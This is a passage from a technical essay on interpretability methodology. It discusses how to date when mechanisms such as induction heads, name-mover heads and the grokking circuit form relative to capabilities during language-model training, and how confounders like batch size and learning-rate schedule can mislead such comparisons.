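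Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), used this arithmetic to explain many reports of emergent abilities, which seem absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. They compared models of different sizes, but the calculation is the same when $p$ rises during training. When they tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. The improvement was smooth when they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct them.

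"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on these tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, one for an exact match and one for picking the right option. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities the model gives to each option.

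A small test set can also make an early ability look absent. At step 1,000 in the invented run, the model gets 3% of whole answers right, so it would score zero on a 20-question test more than half the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance.

Several later studies found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Chen and colleagues still found their breaks when they used continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese test of knowledge. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all improved sharply once the training loss fell below a certain level.

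*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact-match accuracy with the loss on the worst token in the answer, the one most likely to spoil an exact match. This measure changes continuously, but small models trained on addition with different random seeds still had scores that fell into separate clusters. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures of a model's output changed abruptly at the same time. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes the claim that emergence disappears with the right metric, citing tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols.

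These results are good evidence that some jumps are real. But an all-or-nothing score can make even a real jump appear later than it happened, so a researcher should also date C with a continuous measure and check that the order of events stays the same.

An onset is an all-or-nothing score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises smoothly with model size $s$ as $z_s = a \log s + b$. A test that reports only whether $z_s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ will jump from 0 to 1 at one size. Similarly, a gradual change can have an onset just as a sudden one can, so an onset is no evidence that the change was sudden.

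### Following a component or a role

A model can also move a job from one component to another during training. One task Tigges and colleagues studied uses prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". Name-mover heads attend to the right name and copy it into the answer. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, head 6 in layer 4 began to do this after about 4 billion tokens (near step 2,000). It stopped abruptly at about 30 billion tokens (near step 14,000), but the model could still do the task.

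A similar change occurred in successor heads, which promote the next item in a series, such as Friday after Thursday. Head 9 in layer 5 was the model's main successor head until late in training, when it lost this behaviour just as head 0 in layer 11 showed more of it. A researcher who traced the second head back from the finished model would date the mechanism to late in training, long after the capability appeared, and might then reject a correct explanation of how the capability arose.

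For this reason, Tigges and colleagues followed roles. At each checkpoint they scored every head in the model's circuit for how much it behaved like a given type, such as a successor head, then added up the scores and rescaled the total to compare checkpoints. They also checked whether the method for the name task stayed the same as heads changed places, by measuring the share of each stage of the circuit that depended on the heads that should supply it. These shares were generally above 50% and showed no dramatic shifts once the circuit had formed.

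A role's total score can mislead, because ten heads that each score 0.1 give the same total as one head that scores 1.0, but the weak heads may not do the job. Tigges and colleagues also scored only heads in the task's circuit, which they found anew at each checkpoint by searching for the smallest set of connections that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance on the task. They acknowledge that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model does the task badly, are generally not meaningful, so this method can hardly detect M much earlier than C. To date M independently, a researcher should score every head with a test that does not depend on the task, such as the repeated random tokens used for induction heads.

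Tigges and colleagues found that the relevant heads emerged at the same time as the capability or just before it, and concluded that they could be "reasonably sure" the heads were responsible. By the rule for onset intervals, only the cases where a checkpoint had the heads but not the capability show that the heads came first.

### Readable by a probe, used by the model

Researchers may also date a mechanism by training a probe at each checkpoint and noting when it first succeeds. That date marks when the information became readable, not when the model began to use it.

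In a September 2026 preprint, Xun measured readability and use separately in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun tested each model at eight checkpoints, which double from step 1,000 to step 64,000 and end at step 143,000. At each checkpoint, Xun trained a probe to read a target variable that determined the right answer to a prompt. Xun scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

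The probes scored at least 0.99 at every model size from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own answers did not reflect this information until much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answers was 0.52 at step 1,000 and passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint.

Xun then tested whether the models used the information the probes could read. The test, called steering, adds the probe's direction to the residual stream and measures how much this favors the right answer over its closest rival. Xun compared each result with the effect of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction had no distinguishable effect. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the model away from the right answer. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000.

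Xun concludes that information becomes readable long before it affects behaviour, but the probes may have detected only differences in the prompts' wording or layout. The prompts were contrasts in answer format, and even an untrained network carries such surface features from its input into its activations. Xun could have checked this by running the same probes on the untrained model, or by testing whether they learned arbitrary labels for the prompts just as easily, but the paper reports neither test. Xun's measurements also began at step 1,000, when the probes already succeeded, so they can't show when the information became readable.

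The steering results are also hard to interpret. The direction that best separates examples for a probe may not be the one the model uses, in which case steering along it would have little effect even if the model relied on the information. The experiment also could not detect small effects in large models. The largest effect anywhere was 0.016, while the measurement noise was about 0.029 and 0.033 at the two largest sizes.

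Xun specified two hypotheses in advance about how a single onset would shift with model size and training time, and the results for both were indeterminate. A replication on two sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier family of Ai2 models, found effects in the same direction, but smaller. Xun rated the replication "weak", the highest rating the study's rules allowed for fewer than three sizes. The study is a reason to date readability and use separately, but it is not strong evidence about how long the delay between them usually is.

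### Dating many features at once

A researcher using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by rewriting a model's activations as the sum of a few features from a long list, where each feature ideally corresponds to one concept, such as plural nouns. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, feature 500 in one list has no connection to feature 500 in the next.

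A crosscoder learns a single list of features for several checkpoints. If $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $\theta$ for an input $x$, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\, a^\theta(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^\theta_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one set of feature strengths, $f(x)$, with $\sigma$ setting weak ones to zero. The second uses a separate decoder for each checkpoint to reconstruct its activations, $\hat a^\theta(x)$, from those strengths. Each decoder has a vector for every feature, which gives the feature's direction at that checkpoint. The vector's length, the decoder norm, shows how strongly the feature is present there. Training penalises long vectors, so the norm falls close to zero at checkpoints where the feature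 does not help reconstruct the activations.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 Pythia checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. They used the models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Most features absent from the untrained network began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

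This need not conflict with the finding that most Pythia models have induction heads soon after step 1,000. That finding is about attention heads, whereas Ge and colleagues counted features in one middle layer that respond to the second A in a pattern A B … A B. The date given for "induction" could therefore differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on whether a researcher counts the heads or the features as M.

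Ge and colleagues also found that most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier directions. A probe trained on a later checkpoint could therefore fail on an earlier one even if the information was there, so researchers need to train a new probe at each checkpoint.

The decoder norm is closer to a measure of how well a feature can be read from the activations than of whether the model uses it. Ge and colleagues validated the norm by training probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The probes made fewer errors where the norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87 between norm and error. $f(x)$ also draws on activations from every checkpoint, including the finished model. A sizeable norm at step 1,000 therefore shows that the activations at that step vary with the feature, but not that the model was already using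 it.

The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to a task, then ablated the most important ones. Ablating a few tens of features was enough to disrupt the tasks, and keeping only those features was enough to restore performance. One task was to choose the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk", and three of the features involved were each the largest contributor at different points in training. A researcher who followed only one of them would have misdated the mechanism, as with the successor heads.

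Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, designed a measure of when a feature matters for a task. They begin with its indirect effect, $\text{IE}$, which is how much the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one would fall if they set the feature to zero. For checkpoints $c_1$ and $c_2$, the relative indirect effect of feature $i$ is

$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c_2}|}{|\text{IE}_i^{c_1}| + |\text{IE}_i^{c_2}|}.$$

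A value near 0 means the feature matters mainly at $c_1$, and a value near 1 means it matters mainly at $c_2$. With three checkpoints, each checkpoint gets a share of the total. They applied this to a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters after about 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, using tests of subject-verb agreement. A feature that detects the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. A feature that detects prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it mattered almost entirely at the last checkpoint, although accuracy on the tests had levelled off by 4 billion tokens.

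The preposition feature could have become important at any time between the last two checkpoints, which span nearly all of training. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on which checkpoints they chose. They also estimated the indirect effects from gradients instead of ablating each feature, and they caution that these estimates do not guarantee a causal relationship.

The ratio also ignores the overall size of the effects. A feature with effects of 0.1 and 0.3 gets the same value as one with effects of 0.001 and 0.003, which is why the analysis covered only features with large effects. The ratio ignores sign too, so a feature with a harmful effect at one checkpoint and an equally large helpful effect at the next would get 0.5, as if nothing had changed.

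### Variation between seeds

*PolyPythias* also shows how much dates can vary between seeds. It uses summary statistics of the weights to assign each checkpoint to one of five states, and records when each run moves from one state to the next. The table gives the average training step at which each of the first two moves happened, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Parameters | First move | Second move |
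|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 |

The spread across runs shows roughly how far a date can shift by chance, although the states don't correspond to particular mechanisms. At the three smallest sizes, the date of the first move varied by somewhat less than the gap between checkpoints. At 160 million parameters, every run made the first move at the same checkpoint, so any variation was too small to detect with that checkpoint spacing. At 410 million, the dates varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one run, even after the team excluded two seeds with unstable training.

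When onsets vary this much, a researcher should compare M and C within each run before combining the runs. Suppose M is first present at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 in three runs, and C at steps 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000. The ranges overlap, but M comes first in every run. Averages can also hide a reversal. If M is first present at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000, and C at step 5,000 in all three runs, M is earlier on average but comes second in the last run.

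If M and C were equally likely to come first in any run, and there were no ties, M would come first in all five runs only 1 time in 32. Five runs with the same order are therefore fairly good evidence that the order is a regular feature of the training recipe rather than an accident of one seed.

The two unstable seeds at 410 million parameters had loss spikes and sudden drops in performance. The team identified them because their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average on some tasks, but their weight statistics had begun to diverge long before their performance did. Researchers who exclude such runs should set the exclusion rule before dating any changes, because an unstable run may also be the one in which C came first.

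## Using the order of events to rule explanations out

A mechanism can form before the capability whatever role it plays, so seeing it form first establishes little. The reverse order is more informative, because if the model already had the capability at a checkpoint where the mechanism was missing, something else must have produced it.

### The argument and what it assumes

The argument has three steps:

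1. A cause cannot come after its effect. The weights at step 9,000 depend only on the starting weights and the updates so far, so nothing that forms later can have shaped them.
2. At some checkpoint, the model had C but not M.
3. Therefore M did not produce the first appearance of C in that run.

In terms of onset intervals, this requires $b_C \le a_M$. In the bracket example, if the model passes 60% accuracy at step 9,000 and no bracket head passes its test until after step 11,000, then the heads did not give the model that ability, whatever they do later. One such run refutes the claim that a model can only learn to close brackets by forming these heads, but other seeds may differ, so most models could still learn it that way.

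An explanation may also make other predictions about timing, such as that two changes will happen together or that one group of models will come to resemble another with more training. Checkpoints that contradict such a prediction count against the explanation.

Most errors occur at step 2. M may already be acting while it is too weak or spread out for the test to detect. The test counts a head as a bracket head only if it places at least half its attention on the matching bracket, so two heads that each place 40% there would fail but might do the job together. A researcher making this argument should therefore set a low threshold for M and a high one for C, which makes an exclusion harder to obtain and more convincing.

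C may also be a different capability at step 9,000 than at step 20,000. At step 9,000, the model might always close with the most common bracket type in the fragment, which is right whenever there is only one type. By step 20,000, it might be tracking how the brackets nest. Both methods could score above 60%, and the heads could still have produced the later method. The researcher can check by scoring only fragments on which the first method fails.

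Even if step 2 is right, the conclusion applies only to C's first appearance. Heads that form after step 11,000 may have raised accuracy from 60% to 94% or replaced the mechanism that first produced C. The finished model may therefore depend on a mechanism that played no part in C's origin.

### Grokking: a circuit that forms before the jump

In grokking, a network learns its training examples perfectly but does badly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly does well. An obvious explanation is that the network finds the general method just when its performance on new examples improves. One early proposal was that training moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises.

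Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, tested whether the method appears at the jump. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. The same thing happened with five random seeds.

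The researchers first worked out how the finished network does the sum. It treats each number as an angle and adds by rotating. Its score for a possible answer $c$ to $a + b$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}, \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}.$$

The cosines all equal 1 at the right answer and partly cancel at wrong answers. If the weights $\alpha_k$ are all 1, the right answer scores 5. An answer that is too high by 8 gets 0.998 from frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer gets, but −0.99 from frequency 35, and its total is about 1.4.

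Nanda and colleagues then used these five frequencies to define two measures that they could apply throughout training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the part of the network's output that comes from the circuit's frequencies. This loss is low if the circuit can do the sums on its own. For the excluded loss, they deleted the circuit's frequencies and tested what remained on the training pairs. This loss is low if the network can answer from memory and high if it has come to rely on the circuit.

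| Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Begins to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For about 8,000 epochs, the circuit grew while the loss on both training and new pairs stayed flat. This rules out the circuit first appearing at the jump. The jump is also not an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, since the loss, which is a continuous measure, drops suddenly too.

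Both measures use frequencies taken from the finished network, so they can detect only its final circuit. They would miss an early attempt at a general method that used other frequencies, so they could not show that the network had no general method at epoch 1,000. Here the researchers needed to show that the final circuit was present early, and the main risk was a false alarm. A fall in restricted loss shows only that the circuit would work if nothing interfered with it. The excluded loss is better evidence that the network was using the circuit, because deleting those frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs.

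The circuit may still be what lets the network generalise. In the finished network, deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything else from the output lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues propose that the delay occurs because the network first has to lose its memorised answers. Once the circuit can handle the training pairs, memorisation adds to the size of the weights for little benefit, so weight decay removes it. In support of this, the sum of the squared weights falls sharply during the jump. Weaker weight decay delays grokking, and without weight decay or another form of regularisation the network never groks.

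However, the researchers think weight decay probably also drives the growth of the circuit, so changing it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the memorised answers. They also had no way to predict when the jump would happen.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and often stop to question a step, typically with the word "Wait". DeepSeek, which made the R1 reasoning model, reported that this reflection emerged during reinforcement learning (RL). During RL, the model attempts many problems, and training makes the solutions that reached the right answer more likely. If a model already reflects before any RL, the ability can't have first come from RL.

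*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, reports tests of 40 OLMo 2 checkpoints from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The researchers gave each checkpoint problems with worked solutions that contained a deliberate mistake, followed by "Wait,", and checked whether it still reached the right answer. Across six sets of problems, the model recovered from a mistake at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set. When the researchers used the models' own wrong solutions instead, it recovered at least once in 154 combinations.

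One recovery is easy to achieve, since one of the sets had 9,070 questions. The researchers also counted every right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned the mistake, so a model could pass by luck or by ignoring the worked solution. The trend is stronger evidence, because accuracy on the problems with deliberate mistakes generally rose with the amount of pretraining, as did the share of answers that openly pointed out an error. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait,", one checkpoint continued with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8.", but reasoning models stop to reconsider without a cue.

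*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a version fine-tuned to reason. On 500 mathematics problems, the original model reflected in 0.6% of cases and the fine-tuned one in almost 100%. When the researchers gave the original model the fine-tuned model's working, cut off just before the word "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. They concluded that the ability to reflect already existed after pretraining.

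Whether this rules out a later origin depends on how the capability is defined. A model that predicts text tends to continue hesitant, self-questioning reasoning in the same style, so the 18.6% may partly measure imitation. If the capability is reflecting without help on most problems, the original model did not have it. The fine-tuned model was also trained on another reasoning model's written solutions (distillation), so the comparison gives little evidence about what RL itself adds.

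Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for part of the mechanism instead of the behaviour. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model (one with no fine-tuning), with a version distilled from R1. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the activations at positions shortly before the text backtracked (abandoned one approach for another), then subtracted the average over the texts as a whole to get a direction. They then steered the models with these directions and counted how often the models wrote "wait" or "hmm".

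The base model's direction made the distilled model backtrack about as effectively as the distilled model's own direction did, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. In this pair of models, the base model already had a representation that the distilled model came to use as a trigger for backtracking, so fine-tuning did not build the whole mechanism. Fine-tuning could still have contributed a lot, since the behaviour itself was missing from the base model.

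The direction Ward and colleagues found is only one component of the mechanism. It was active in many places where the distilled model did not backtrack, and sometimes inactive where it did, so it probably represents something broader than backtracking. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though the direction had a much larger effect.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 runs in which RL started directly from a base model that almost never used the word "wait". Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One model improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. RL therefore seldom introduced the word, and could greatly improve accuracy without it.

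Olmo 3's checkpoints show where the model got the word. It appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after the next stage, which focused on skills and included reasoning traces in its text. Other developers had fine-tuned 14 models on such traces, starting from base models that did not use the word, and 13 of the 14 used it.

The exception among the 18 RL runs was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the RL-trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues suggest that the habit was latent in the base model because its pretraining had included more reasoning and synthetic data. They may be right, but without a separate test for latent habits, the same explanation could be given for any exception.

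RL may still have changed the habit after it appeared. During Olmo 3's RL, the use of "wait" rose from about 5 to about 12 per 1,000 tokens, although a different RL method starting from the same base did not increase it. The word also became a better sign of an error. When the researchers planted an arithmetic error, the model wrote "wait" soon afterwards 47.1% of the time before RL and 73.7% after it, compared with 19.9% and 25.4% when the step was correct.

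Using the word is also different from actually reflecting. A panel of annotators labelled 60 sentences from the Olmo 3 base model and the final RL checkpoint. Weighted by how often each type of sentence occurred, the share of sentences that revised an earlier step rose from 1.3% before RL to 15.9% after it. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model learned to use the word before RL and learned most of the revising during it. One of two language models that judged the same sentences found a fall instead, from 26.0% to 12.9%. Researchers who use an automated judge to date reflection should therefore check it against human labels, as the Essential AI researchers did for the classifier they used to detect open corrections.

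RL did not introduce the word "wait" in most of these models, and some ability to correct mistakes existed before RL. RL may still have made reflection more frequent and more accurate in models that already had traces of it.

### Induction heads and attention sinks

Many heads in a trained language model place most of their attention on the first token, whatever the text. Researchers call these heads attention sinks. Because both sinks and induction heads develop during pretraining, people sometimes treat them as parts of a single transition in which attention patterns emerge.

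Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared the two in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are standard transformers trained on different text. OLMoE was trained on the same text as OLMo 1B but is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of the sub-networks in a layer. Xu scored each head by the ratio of its attention on its target to its attention on other positions, and required a ratio of at least 50 for an induction head and 30 for a sink.

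The table shows how many tokens each model had read at the first tested checkpoint that met each condition.

| Model | 3 induction heads | 10% of heads are sinks | 50% of heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 41 billion | 419 billion |

Xu concludes that the two transitions are 10 to 20 times apart in tokens in the two OLMo models. The evidence is clearest for OLMo 1B. According to Xu's tables, it had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens and still had no sinks at 52 billion. The share of heads that were sinks then jumped from 7.4% at 117 billion to 70.3% at 264 billion. This rules out a single transition in that run, as well as the idea that sinks produced the first induction heads. However, Xu's text places the first sink at 10 billion tokens, which conflicts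 with the tables. If the text is right, it is uncertain whether sinks or induction heads appeared first, though the jump in the share of sinks still came much later.

The figure for OLMoE depends heavily on the choice of milestone. Its earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already had at least five induction heads and about nine sinks (3.5% of its heads), so we can't tell which appeared first. The gap between three induction heads and 10% sinks is a factor of two, and it is a factor of 21 only with the 50% milestone.

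In Pythia 1B, both changes fall between the tested checkpoints at about 1 billion and 6 billion tokens. Xu attributes this to the spacing of the checkpoints and does not claim that the changes happened together. Pythia has public checkpoints within that gap, at steps 1,000 and 2,000. In a separate check of the thresholds, Xu found a head with an induction ratio of 125 at step 1,000. Counting the sinks at those two checkpoints might settle the order.

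The two changes could still have a common cause that affects induction heads first, or induction heads could be a prerequisite for sinks. Each model comes from a single training run, so another seed might show a different gap.

Xu's study also includes a test that missed an active component. Head 1 in layer 6 of OLMoE was one of the strongest induction heads at the first checkpoint, with a ratio of 156, but its ratio had fallen to 1 by the end of training. It had begun to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. Ablating the head in the finished model still lowered accuracy on the induction task by 3.1 percentage points, a large share of the 4–5% baseline.

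Another head had never passed the induction test, yet ablating it reduced performance by 3.2 points, compared with about half a point for randomly chosen heads in the same layer. Xu concludes that finding earlier occurrences is part of the induction circuit, although the test only detects heads that attend to the next token. A researcher who found no heads passing this test at some checkpoint could not safely conclude that no part of the circuit was active.

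### Clusters that might be stages

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal, Saphra and colleagues (2022) used checkpoints to test whether the weaker cluster of their text classifiers was just an earlier stage of the better one. They fine-tuned BERT on three tasks, including deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Some of the models relied on shared words, so they tended to fail on pairs like "Can a dog outrun a horse?" and "Can a horse outrun a dog?", while others did better.

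To group the models, the researchers took two sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and measured the loss of the mixtures between them. The barrier between two models is

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \big(\alpha\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big)\Big].$$

If both models have a loss of 0.3 and the worst mixture, halfway between them, has a loss of 0.8, the barrier is 0.5. This measure can miss a bump when one model has a much higher loss than the other, because the bump may lie below the straight line joining their losses. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the largest barrier on any stretch of the path, which they call the convexity gap. Models with small gaps between them formed clusters, and a model's cluster predicted how well it did on the reordered questions.

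If the weaker cluster were an earlier stage, all its models should move towards the better cluster as training continues. In the checkpoints from the question task, only models near the boundary did so, while the central ones settled further into the weaker cluster. Slower learning therefore can't explain all the weaker models, at least over the length of these runs, though it may explain those near the boundary.

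For the central models, ruling the explanation out depends on how long the runs lasted. Nanda and colleagues' network also showed no improvement on new examples for thousands of epochs before it generalised, so a model that hasn't changed yet may still change. The central classifiers were moving in the wrong direction, which makes a late switch less likely, but only longer training could test whether one would happen.

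## Checking for other causes that would give the same order

If a model has C at a checkpoint where it lacks M, then M did not produce C, because a cause has to come before its effect. If it has M at a checkpoint where it lacks C, M may have produced C later, but so may something else, since many things that come before C have no influence on it.

Epidemiologists often face this problem because they can seldom run experiments on people. *The Environment and Disease*, a 1965 paper by the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill, lists nine things to consider before concluding that something in the environment causes a disease. One is the order of events, which Hill called temporality. He gave the example that a diet might lead to a slowly developing disease, or the early stages of the disease might lead people to change their diet. Hill thought that none of the nine could prove or disprove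 a cause, and he wanted researchers to ask whether any other explanation of the facts was at least as likely.

If a mechanism M forms before a capability C, there are four main explanations other than M producing C. Something about the training may have produced both. An unmeasured mechanism may have formed alongside M and produced C. M may be easier to learn than C. Or the test for M may detect M at an earlier stage of its development than the test for C detects C.

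### A shared cause in the training setup

The mercury in a barometer often falls before a storm, but barometers don't affect the weather. A drop in air pressure causes both events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) uses this example to explain an idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two events happen together more often than chance would allow, then either one causes the other or an earlier event causes both. With an earlier common cause $Z$, the two events should be unrelated once we take $Z$ into account:

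$$p(M \cap C \mid Z) = p(M \mid Z)\,p(C \mid Z).$$

Reichenbach said that a common cause $Z$ "screens off" one event from the other. For example, once the air pressure has dropped, a storm is just as likely whether or not the barometer is broken.

Suppose a researcher has many training runs, half with large batches and half with small ones. M appears early in 80% of the large-batch runs and 20% of the small-batch runs. C appears early at the same rates, and neither affects the other. Over all the runs, C appears early in 68% of those where M did and in 32% of those where M did not, so an early M seems to roughly double the chance of an early C. Among the large-batch runs alone, C appears early in 80% of runs whether or not M did.

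Batch size really does have this kind of influence on at least one mechanism. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models with different batch sizes (the number of text chunks in each update) and context sizes (the number of tokens in each chunk). They followed the attention score of the best induction head in each model and dated the heads to the point where the score began its climb. With batch size $B$ and context size $L$, the training step at which this happened was approximately

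$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,L^{0.62}}.$$

The predicted and observed dates, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, although the researchers trained only the models with up to 350 million parameters and took the larger ones from Pythia. They repeated six setups with three seeds each, and the dates barely changed.

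Pythia's batches contain 1,024 chunks of 2,048 tokens, so the equation puts the start of induction head formation at about step 390 for every model size. The developers had therefore largely fixed this timing before they trained any of the models.

Training settings may also have determined when other components formed. Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier work by Aoyama and Wilcox, who found that batch size had a similar effect on the timing of attention heads that follow grammatical relations as on that of induction heads. Across models trained with different batch sizes, the two kinds of head would therefore tend to form earlier or later together, even if neither affected the other.

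Larger batches make induction heads appear earlier when time is measured in steps but later when it is measured in tokens. With a context size of 1,024, the equation puts their appearance at step 2,800 for a batch size of 16 and step 1,300 for a batch size of 128, but the first model has trained on about 46 million tokens by then and the second on about 170 million. The order of M and C within one run is the same in either unit, but a comparison of dates across runs with different batch sizes can change with the unit.

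The training text is another possible shared cause. Induction heads are useful only if pairs of tokens recur. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) explains that induction heads do not emerge from text in which each token depends only on the one before it, because such text often lacks consistent repeated patterns. Looking back at earlier tokens improves a model's predictions when the text contains pairs that always go together, such as "Avada" and "Kedavra" in the Harry Potter books.

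Aoyama and colleagues measured how much repetition is enough. They trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled two quantities: how often a token recurred after an earlier pair A B, and how often B then followed it again. They called these frequency and reliability. Their fitted boundary for the formation of induction heads was

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

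B has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are such recurrences, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are.

In natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found that repetition affected how strongly induction heads formed, but found no significant effect on when they formed. This is weak evidence against an effect on timing, because the correlation was large (−0.64) and they had too few setups to distinguish it from chance. Repetition may also help a model learn other ways of using its context, so a dataset with a lot of repetition could produce both strong induction heads and good in-context learning without the heads being responsible for all of the improvement.

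A researcher can test for a shared cause by changing it and seeing whether the dates of M and C move. If M's date moves and C's does not, M did not determine C's date. If both move, the result is ambiguous, because the change may have affected C directly or through M. A setting that affects the whole network is therefore a poor choice for this test. A larger context size, for example, puts more tokens in each update, increases the number of repeated pairs, and makes the earlier occurrence of a pair harder to find among the other tokens. Aoyama and colleagues found that a larger context made induction heads appear after fewer training steps, while other researchers, using a task that isolates the difficulty of retrieval, found that it made them appear later. It is better to change the data in a way that should affect M and little else.

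The learning-rate schedule can also cause several changes at about the same time. Developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training and lower it later, which affects the whole network. An easy check is to measure when several abilities unrelated to M start to improve. If spelling, arithmetic and knowledge of capital cities all start to improve about 2,000 steps after M appears, M's appearance probably marks a general stage of training. If only C starts to improve then, a general explanation is less likely.

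### Why everything in one run seems to be related

Many researchers measure M and C at a series of checkpoints and correlate the two scores. A high correlation from a single run is weak evidence, because almost everything a model learns improves as training continues.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries, so years with high seas tend to be years with expensive bread. Nobody thinks one affects the other, and there is no reason to suspect a common cause.

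The table shows invented scores for two abilities, A and B, at seven checkpoints of one run.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 35 | 50 | 55 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 22 | 34 | 42 | 50 | 60 |
| Change in A | | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Change in B | | 10 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

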